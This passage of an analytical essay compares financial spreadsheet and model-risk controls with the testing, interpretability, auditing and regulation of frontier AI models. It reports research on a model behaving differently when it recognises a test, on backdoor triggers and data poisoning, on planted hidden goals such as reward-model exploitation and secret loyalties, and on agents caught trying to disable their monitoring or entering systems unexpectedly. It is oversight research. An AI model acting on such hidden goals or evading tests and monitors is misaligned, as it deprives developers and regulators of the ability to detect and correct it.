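He also recommended what he called paranoid testing, which uses inputs that an attacker or a dishonest employee might choose. AI developers call this red-teaming, and AI has greatly reduced the work involved. In October 2026 Anthropic described an automated system that attacks the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The company compared the system with outside experts who had competed for prizes to beat the same filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the experts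 had taken weeks or months.

Even the best testers can't try every input. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a certain three-token phrase, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 10^15 such phrases, so a developer testing a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, the model's output sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like an evaluation. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Spreadsheet auditors did not have this problem, because a formula gives the same total whether or not anyone is checking it.

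Good results on one kind of test may not carry over to other situations either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trained a model on one kind of case and tested it on similar ones would see an improvement, and might wrongly assume the model had improved everywhere. This is a strong reason to want some way of inspecting the model's internals.

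### Looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. At each step the model calculates many intermediate values, called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these values. Researchers can record which texts make a neuron strongly active. If those texts are all about legal contracts, for example, the neuron probably has something to do with contracts.

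For years, the standard view was that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which would make them nearly impossible to interpret one by one. Researchers therefore trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activations as a combination of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. This was an advance, but it meant that reviewers relied on the autoencoder's version of the activations, which can be wrong.

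Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) has since found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which weakens the reason for translating. Reviewers might be able to read many neurons directly, which would make weights more like formulas than they seemed a year or two ago.

Reading every neuron would still take a person decades. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons, spending one minute on each of the 5 million neurons would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work. An AI system could do it much faster, but a correct label for every neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Similarly, someone could have correctly labelled every cell in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, including the one for "relative change in hazard rate", without noticing that the formula in that cell was wrong.

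Some researchers no longer aim to read a model completely. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team now takes a "more pragmatic" approach, built around tasks on today's models where the team can measure whether a method works. One of the cases that influenced him was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team still introduced its research by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

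Panko distinguished inspecting a spreadsheet, which means reading all of it to find as many errors as possible, from auditing it, which means sampling parts of it for signs of trouble. By these definitions, interpretability today is a form of auditing. Anthropic already uses it regularly and includes evidence from it in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

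A developer who has just trained a new version of a model has an easier question than how the whole model works, namely what has changed. Comparing the activations instead of the weights can reduce the differences to a short list that a person can read. Researchers call this model diffing, and a common way to do it is as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same large collection of texts and record their activations at the same point in the calculation.
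2. Express both sets of activations in one shared dictionary of features. Anthropic researchers introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, in 2024.
3. Rank the features by how much their strength differs between the versions.
4. Read the texts on which the top features are strongest, to guess what each one stands for.
5. Artificially raise or lower each of these features while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes as expected.

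Suppose a feature for legal contracts has an average strength of 0.4 in both versions, while one for flattery rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The reviewer would look at the flattery feature first. A comparison like this might have helped reviewers notice the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. The fifth step is necessary because a feature can grow stronger along with a fault without causing it.

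OpenAI's researchers used the method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025) to study why training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after this training and found that one, which they called a "toxic persona", had become much more active. Raising the feature's activation in the original model produced bad answers, and lowering it in the retrained model reduced them. A reviewer could therefore use this feature as a warning sign even before bad answers turn up in testing.

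Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a simpler comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025). They ran a model on random text before and after extra training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference on the first few tokens was often enough to reveal the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference back into the model, it wrote passages resembling its training data. The models they studied included some trained on bad medical advice and some trained by subliminal learning, which a review of the training data would probably miss.

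The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Most models in the study were trained on one narrow subject, whereas a frontier developer normally trains a model on many. The method is therefore likely more useful for checking a small, specialised update than a whole new model.

### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers have also run the AI equivalent of Panko's planted-error experiments. They train a model to have a hidden fault, then ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

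The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They first trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

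Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used a mix of sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to expose the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the goal.

This result favours inspection over testing alone, but four teams are a very small sample. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, which the fourth lacked, so the contest can't show how much each contributed. This matters less for a developer checking its own model, because it has both.

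In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent with similar tools. A single investigation found the planted goal 13 percent of the time. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. As with the students in groups of three, pooling findings helped, but a lot still went undiscovered. But running an agent again costs little, and later models may do better.

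*AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the models, particularly those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves were little help to the agent, which didn't always make good use of their results.

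That goes against the simple lesson of the 2025 contest, most likely because the two kinds of check suit different faults. A secret loyalty tends to appear in some answers if the tester asks about enough subjects, but a fault that only an exact phrase sets off may never appear in testing.

Researchers planted all these faults, and as with spreadsheet errors, people may tend to plant faults that are unusually easy to find. The traces that Minder and colleagues found may be a similar artefact, since they were clearest in models with unusually narrow training. Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones, because researchers often train their models to deny the hidden behaviour, and a fault that arises by accident may not be concealed in this way. Success rates from these experiments are useful for comparing methods, but a poor guide to how many real faults a developer would find.

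### Two readings of Anthropic's data review

Anthropic searched its training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, but stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing new. In October 2026 it also retired the wider goal that the review belonged to, while it considers which goals would help most with alignment.

The reassuring interpretation is that the existing reviews work and the data contains few serious conflicts. Checking the same thing twice takes time that staff could spend on something else, and, as an accountant would recognise, it is normal to drop a control that never finds anything.

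Alternatively, the new review and the existing ones may miss the same things. Panko's groups of three never found an error that all their members had overlooked, and anyone who saw only their agreement might have concluded that no errors were left. A review that relies on Claude to spot conflicts can find only the kinds that Claude recognises.

Finding no faults in a sample also does not show that the whole dataset is free of them. If reviewers check n examples at random and none is faulty, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03 percent for 10,000 examples. If the reviewers catch only 60 percent of the faults they see, as in the spreadsheet experiments, the limit rises to 0.05 percent. A dataset of 10 million examples could still contain up to 5,000 faulty ones, 20 times the 250 documents that were enough in the data poisoning experiments. Anthropic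 has not published the size of its sample.

Both readings may be partly right, since obvious faults may be rare and reviewers may be missing subtle ones. Anthropic could learn more by planting faulty examples in the next sample. If it planted 50 and the reviewers found 45, finding no other faults would be much stronger evidence that there were few to find than if they had caught only 10. The planted examples would have to include subtle faults, or the test would overstate the reviewers' ability to find them.

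Anthropic has tested its overall case for the safety of its models in a similar way, by applying its arguments to models it had deliberately given a fault. It published the results in its risk reports, but said the testing was less extensive than it had originally intended.

### How banks check models they cannot read through

Banks have long relied on statistical models that are too complicated to check by reading. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sent its supervisors a letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Attached to it was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a longer text written with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It asked banks to validate their models in three ways:

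- by examining the theory, assumptions and data behind the model;
- by monitoring the model in use, including comparing its estimates with those of other models;
- by comparing what it predicted with what later happened, which the guidance called outcomes analysis.

Outcomes analysis can show a supervisor that something is wrong with a spreadsheet, even if the supervisor has never opened it and nobody has found the error in its formulas. Suppose a bank calculates a value-at-risk figure that its losses should exceed on only one day in 100, or less than once on average in 60 trading days. If a formula error halved the figure, and daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, losses would exceed it on about 12 percent of days, or about seven times in 60 days.

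The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have no stake in the model's approval. These critics need the right incentives, enough technical knowledge, and enough influence to get the model changed. Complaints from a model's users are not a substitute, because users are less likely to object to a result that suits them.

This guidance was in place nine months before a JPMorgan trader asked for pressure on the reviewers of the faulty value-at-risk model. It warned that spreadsheets used to produce estimates were "particularly prone to model risk". The bank had an independent review group, as the guidance recommended, but the group apparently lacked the influence to resist being hurried. The traders had no incentive to question a figure that allowed them larger positions.

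Frontier developers could adopt effective challenge almost unchanged. It requires a reviewer to have influence as well as independence from the author, which is more than PricewaterhouseCoopers required. OpenAI's expert testers were independent but had no power to stop the release when they said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off.

Outcomes analysis is harder to transfer to AI. A bank learns each evening whether the day's losses exceeded its estimate. A developer can measure everyday behaviour in a similar way, such as how often a coding agent's work passes its tests or has to be undone. But it can't test its estimate of the risk of disaster by waiting for a series of disasters. Models that forecast many years ahead pose a milder version of this problem, and the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for them until the outcomes are known. Near misses, such as agents caught trying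 to disable their monitoring, might serve that purpose for AI.

### The banking guidance now in force

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis but is looser in other respects. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year under SR 11-7, and they now set the frequency themselves. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

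The scope is also narrower. The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so it would probably cover JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation but not the invoice spreadsheet. Generative AI and AI agents are also out of scope, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves which controls these systems need.

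The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, said the three agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. These are the regulators with the most experience of checking models by their results, but they have not yet said how to apply such checks to the models whose logic is hardest to inspect.

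## Outside audit, and whether the spreadsheet controls worked

Companies controlled their spreadsheets largely because they expected someone to check them. PricewaterhouseCoopers could only recommend its twelve controls, but under Section 404 executives had to vouch for their company's internal control, an outside auditor tested it, and the company had to publish any serious failing. AI developers already use many similar controls. They differ more from companies under Section 404 in who checks the controls and what happens when one fails.

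### Signatures, samples and inspectors

Other sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives personally responsible for their company's reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. An executive who signs knowing that the report is false risks up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful. Prosecutors have rarely brought such charges, but the risk made executives nervous enough to ask the managers below them to sign for their own areas. The owner of a critical spreadsheet could therefore end up signing for it.

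The auditor then tests samples. For the invoice spreadsheet and others like it, the auditor might list the year's formula changes, pick 25, and ask for the request, the test result and the independent sign-off behind each. The auditor would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one missing sign-off if staff had skipped it on one change in ten, but only a 40 percent chance if they had skipped it on one in fifty. Samples of this size usually expose a control that staff generally ignore, but they often miss a rare lapse like Fannie Mae's.

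AS 2201 lets auditors test an automated control very lightly if the company also controls changes to the program, because a program does the same thing every time unless someone changes it. This approach would suit AI developers well. To test whether servers load only approved weights, an auditor could try to load a file without a valid signature, and then check who can change the software that verifies signatures.

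The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients and at least every three years otherwise. In its 2010 inspections of eight large firms, it examined 309 audits of internal control. In 46 of these, or 15 percent, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share rose to 22 percent the next year. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so these figures overstate the general rate. Without the inspections, investors could not have told those 46 opinions from the others.

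Inspections matter more because the company pays its own auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The Act banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit. It also required independent directors to hire the auditor, rather than the managers whose work the auditor would check.

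### Whether the accounts improved

Ineffective controls may have been more common than the 12 percent of early audits that found them. Panko pointed out that only larger companies had to comply at first, and auditors concentrated on whatever was strikingly out of control. Audit Analytics, a research firm that counts these filings differently, put the share of adverse opinions at about 16 percent for the first year and under 5 percent by 2010. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, fell from roughly 1,800 in 2006 to fewer than 800 in 2009.

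The fall in adverse opinions may mean that controls improved, but it could also mean that auditors looked less hard, and the PCAOB told them in 2007 to concentrate on fewer controls. Rice and Weber (2012) tested the opinions by looking at companies that later restated their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third of these companies had reported a weakness at the time, and the share was falling.

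A follow-up by Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) suggests why. They found no sign that companies were punished more for having hidden a weakness. After a restatement, lawsuits and dismissals of managers were more likely at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses beforehand. A finance director who knew this would have had a reason to argue to the auditor that a weakness wasn't material.

Other research does connect controls with the quality of the accounts. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals, the amounts a company has to estimate before cash changes hands, such as expected losses on unpaid invoices. The accruals improved after the companies fixed the weaknesses. Grant, Miller and Alali (2008) found more accounting errors at companies with weak IT controls. The problems also extended beyond the published accounts, as Li and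 colleagues (2012) found that managers at companies with weak IT controls made less accurate profit forecasts.

A badly run company is likely to have both weak controls and bad accounts, so these studies can't show that one caused the other. Iliev (2010) came closer to an experiment. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could put off complying, so the paper compared companies just above and just below that line. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, paid about twice as much for their audits, and lost market value.

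Section 404 probably did make accounts somewhat more reliable, then. How much of that came from controlling spreadsheets is another matter.

### Paperwork and errors

The Act changed the paperwork. Studies from the 1990s that Panko collected describe organisations with hardly any policy on spreadsheets. A few years later, companies like BNSF had inventories, named owners and read-only archives. Testing lagged behind. Most of the finance professionals in Panko's 2005 poll seemed to use "testing" to mean looking the file over.

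Nobody appears to have measured error rates in the same companies before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. Powell and colleagues found a lower error rate in 2008 than older audits had, but the studies used different spreadsheets and counted different things as errors, so the difference can't be credited to the Act.

There is also good reason to expect a small effect, because inventories and passwords don't correct formulas that are already wrong. They help stop people from adding new errors unnoticed or using an old copy by mistake. Finding existing errors requires inspecting the logic or testing the results, which were the controls companies did least. Telling staff to be more careful wouldn't have helped much either. Panko argued that people's error rates hardly drop below a certain level, however careful they are. In four large studies of professional software, between 1.5 and 2.6 percent of lines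 contained a fault.

In Britain, by contrast, the law required outside auditors to examine certain spreadsheets themselves. In 2003 Panko interviewed the heads of two firms that did this work, each auditing about three dozen files a year. Neither had ever seen a major spreadsheet without errors. About 5 percent of the files had errors serious enough to have had major consequences, or about three or four files a year across both firms. Because only one auditor checked each file, the audits probably missed at least half the errors.

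A Section 404 auditor mostly asks whether the company has a working control, while the British auditors asked whether the spreadsheet was right. Outside checks on AI developers likewise either examine the company's procedures or test the model.

### The case that it cost too much

Before the rules took effect, the SEC estimated that a company would spend about $91,000 a year on management's part of the work. After the first year, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. They had spent an average of $4.36 million, including the auditor's fees. Large companies pay more than average, but the SEC's estimate was still far too low. In a later SEC survey, the average cost fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2.

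Small companies had the strongest complaint, because much of the cost is the same regardless of company size. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies near the $75 million threshold deliberately stayed below it, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. This is a loss to the economy that surveys of audit fees would not include.

However, exempting small companies was expensive too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that between 2007 and 2014 the exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees but lost $719 million in profits because of weaknesses they failed to fix, and that investors overvalued them by $935 million because they had not disclosed their weaknesses. The last two figures are much less certain than the fee savings because they depend on a statistical guess at which companies had weaknesses to disclose.

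Audit fees would hardly trouble a frontier developer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. At that rate, the company takes in $4.36 million in about 34 minutes. It would worry instead about delay, demands on the time of scarce researchers, and secrets leaking through the auditors. A small developer could well be in the position of the companies below the $75 million line, which is an argument for limiting any audit rule to the largest developers.

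### What security certificates cover

The certificates that AI developers most often show their customers are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs, so the method will look familiar. The company describes a system and its controls, and an accounting firm reports on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report is worth much more because the accountants also test samples over a period of months to see whether the controls worked.

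A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. Processing integrity, meaning whether a system's results are complete and accurate, comes closest to the correctness that spreadsheet controls were meant to protect. OpenAI's published description of its Type 2 report for business products lists all of them except processing integrity.

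ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to suit them and keeps reviewing the result. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter check every year. A newer standard, ISO 42001, applies the same approach to developing and using AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO 42001.

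These audits are useful because an outsider who samples the access lists would probably find a departed employee's account that still works. But the company decides which systems to include, and it usually includes the service that handles customers' data, because customers ask for the certificate. A developer could hold every certificate mentioned here even if no auditor has looked at the server where it keeps an unreleased model. The certificates also don't show which attackers a company could stop. RAND's scale separates a company that could stop a lone hacker from one that could stop an intelligence service, but both could pass a SOC 2 audit.

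The results are also less public. A company shows its SOC 2 report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so others may never learn of a finding that would count as a material weakness in a financial audit.

### The EU, California and New York

Appendix 4.5 of the EU's Code of Practice covers checks that security measures work, including outside security reviews, frequent mock attacks on networks and buildings, rewards for people who report flaws, and integrity tests for staff. Elsewhere in the Code, developers agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Together these provisions cover both the security procedures and the model itself, whereas Section 404 never covered both the procedures for spreadsheets and the spreadsheets themselves.

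Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and in serious cases restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them. The developer's full safety report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so a bad report can't move the share price the way a disclosed material weakness does.

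California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The requirement therefore covers the correctness of the weights as well as their secrecy. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, faces a fine. Section 404 is similar in that the company designs its own controls and then has to answer for them.

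SB 53 lacks an audit requirement and a serious penalty. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to be audited. (A stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an audit every year.) The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The duty to report incidents also has a gap, because unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer might have nothing to report under that heading.

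As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and likewise doesn't require an outside audit. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million.

### Reviewers and internal auditors

Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. METR's October 2026 assessment gives an idea of what such a review is like. A financial auditor has to conclude that internal control is either effective or not, whereas METR wrote a reasoned assessment. Careful readers can learn much more from an assessment like that, but it is easier for everyone else to quote selectively.

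Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment and to its own August risk report would be less of a problem if a reviewer who had read the removed text published a verdict on it. The reviewer could say in one sentence whether any of the redacted caveats to the company's security controls undermined a control, and an attacker would learn very little from that. Financial audits already work this way, since investors read the auditor's opinion but never see the working papers.

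Anthropic is also willing to have evaluators embedded in the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus. Embedded outsiders see more than visitors do, but where they sit matters. Banking supervisors keep permanent staff at the largest American banks. The *New York Times* reported in May 2012 that about 110 of them were at JPMorgan, but none worked in the offices of the unit that was losing billions. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake if it seated evaluators with the team that tests finished models and kept them away from the people who write the reward rules.

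Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argued for internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board instead of to the managers they check. They have full access all year, can tell directors which safety practices don't work, and give outside auditors and worried staff someone to approach. Schuett conceded that such a team may be ineffective. Its members have careers in the company, and few people understand both auditing and AI. Under the EU's Code, developers similarly make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the management of serious risks is working.

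Allfirst's internal auditors missed John Rusnak's fraud. An internal audit team is most useful where an outside auditor will later test its work, as happens under Section 404. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit. The lowest is a short audit that takes much of what the company provides on trust, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would help readers judge how far to rely on an auditor's approval. SOC 2 only partly does this by separating Type 1 from Type 2.

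### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with the US government in September 2026. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up a team and hire an outside auditor to check that its models are safe (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They are to announce a plan for internal controls by the same day, and should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

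On paper, the accord closely resembles Sarbanes-Oxley, with internal controls, an outside auditor and independent directors, but it is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have also set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no audit a year later.

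The order is also strange, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor can't give an opinion without a standard to compare the company with. The PCAOB adopted its standard before the first audits. The AI companies' standards will also be "internal", so six auditors may check six different things. No inspector is due to check the auditors, and the published deadlines don't require a company to disclose a bad result.

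The controls concern how models behave. According to the White House, they should monitor alignment in critical areas and make sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible priority after a year in which models from several companies did get into systems this way. But an auditor could do everything the published deadlines require without checking who can copy the weights.

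The accord still has some value as a first step. Companies that have announced an auditor will find it awkward to dismiss one, and Section 404 acquired most of its detail after Congress passed it. But auditors and advisers were then working out how to meet a legal duty. The accord creates no such duty, so a company that loses interest can stop following it.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so Section 404 now applies to a frontier developer whose main business is its model, though it will take a while to have any effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, lists the company as a non-accelerated filer, as is usual for newly listed companies. It does not list Anthropic as an "emerging growth company", because the company's revenue is far too high. Emerging growth companies are exempt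 from the auditor's part of Section 404 for up to five years.

Under the SEC's long-standing rules, a newly public company does not need a management assessment or an auditor's attestation until its second annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December and the SEC does not change the rules, its first assessment and attestation will cover its controls as of 31 December 2027 and will be due around the end of February 2028.

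JPMorgan's losses of 2012 suggest that that audit would cover controls on figures that feed the accounts, but not controls on a spreadsheet used to measure risk. The bank restated its first-quarter profit downwards by $459 million and disclosed a material weakness in how its Chief Investment Office checked the prices of its trades, which fed the accounts. The disclosed weakness did not include the faulty value-at-risk spreadsheet, although that had helped to let the positions grow. The SEC later fined the bank $200 million over the episode.

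For Anthropic, the division might look like this:

| System | Would a financial audit reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens and billing customers | Yes | It produces the revenue figure |
| Valuing convertible notes | Yes | It can change the reported profit or loss by billions |
| Records of computing contracts | Yes | They determine costs and future commitments |
| Shared code stores and staff accounts | Partly | Only where billing or accounting depends on them |
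| Stored weights | Barely | They probably have little or no value in the accounts |
| Training data and reward rules | No | They produce no accounting figure |
| Safety tests and risk reports | No | They are not part of the accounts |

The first three rows involve very large sums. A 1 percent error in counting tokens would have changed third-quarter revenue by $168 million. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to revaluing notes as the share price rose. An auditor will examine that valuation closely, and if it is in a spreadsheet, the 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers list will apply to it almost unchanged.

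Weights are treated so differently because US accounting rules generally make a company record research and development as an expense when it spends the money, so a model that cost billions to train may hardly appear among its assets. A wrong reward rule concerns the auditor even less, because if it makes the model worse and customers leave, the accounts will still correctly report the lower revenue.

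In 2023 the SEC tried to extend internal accounting controls to source code. It sued the software company SolarWinds after Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update that about 18,000 customers received. The SEC argued, among other things, that the company's source code was a vital asset, so weak passwords and poor access control were failures of its internal accounting controls. A federal judge rejected that argument in July 2024 because accounting controls cover only accounting, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The ruling does not bind other courts, but model weights are very similar to source code as an asset, so a claim that Section 404 protects them would probably fail.

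Securities law does more through disclosure. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, in the filing, Anthropic described its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also admitted that its measures for complying with export controls had not always worked. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that misaligned behaviour by its own models, which it uses to write code and do research, could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline.

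These are frank statements for a company selling shares, but they are warnings about what could happen. A material weakness is a finding about the company's current controls, and an auditor has tested it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the company wrote so much about dangers to shareholders and so little about dangers to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. That would cover the missing dangers, but unless somebody tested its contents, it would still be a long list of things that might go wrong.

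A theft of model weights would now be harder to keep secret. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the US Attorney General asks for a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material. SB 53 imposes no duty to disclose a theft unless someone is hurt, so in this respect the SEC rule now protects Anthropic's shareholders better than SB 53 protects Californians.

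Anthropic's shareholders can do less with the information than shareholders at most companies, and can mainly respond by selling their shares. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses most of the directors. ARC Morgan found finance chiefs losing their jobs after a material weakness, but it studied companies whose owners could usually force a change in management.

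The fourth row of the table may matter most. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including some of the code that counts tokens and bills customers. By early 2028 an audit firm will have to decide whether one instance of Claude can count as an independent approver of a change that another instance wrote, and PCAOB inspectors may later review that decision. If the auditor insists on a human approver for billing code, Anthropic will need agent permissions and logs that can prove a human approved each change. The same repositories and account systems could then enforce the control on reward rules with little extra work, though no law would require the company to use them that way.
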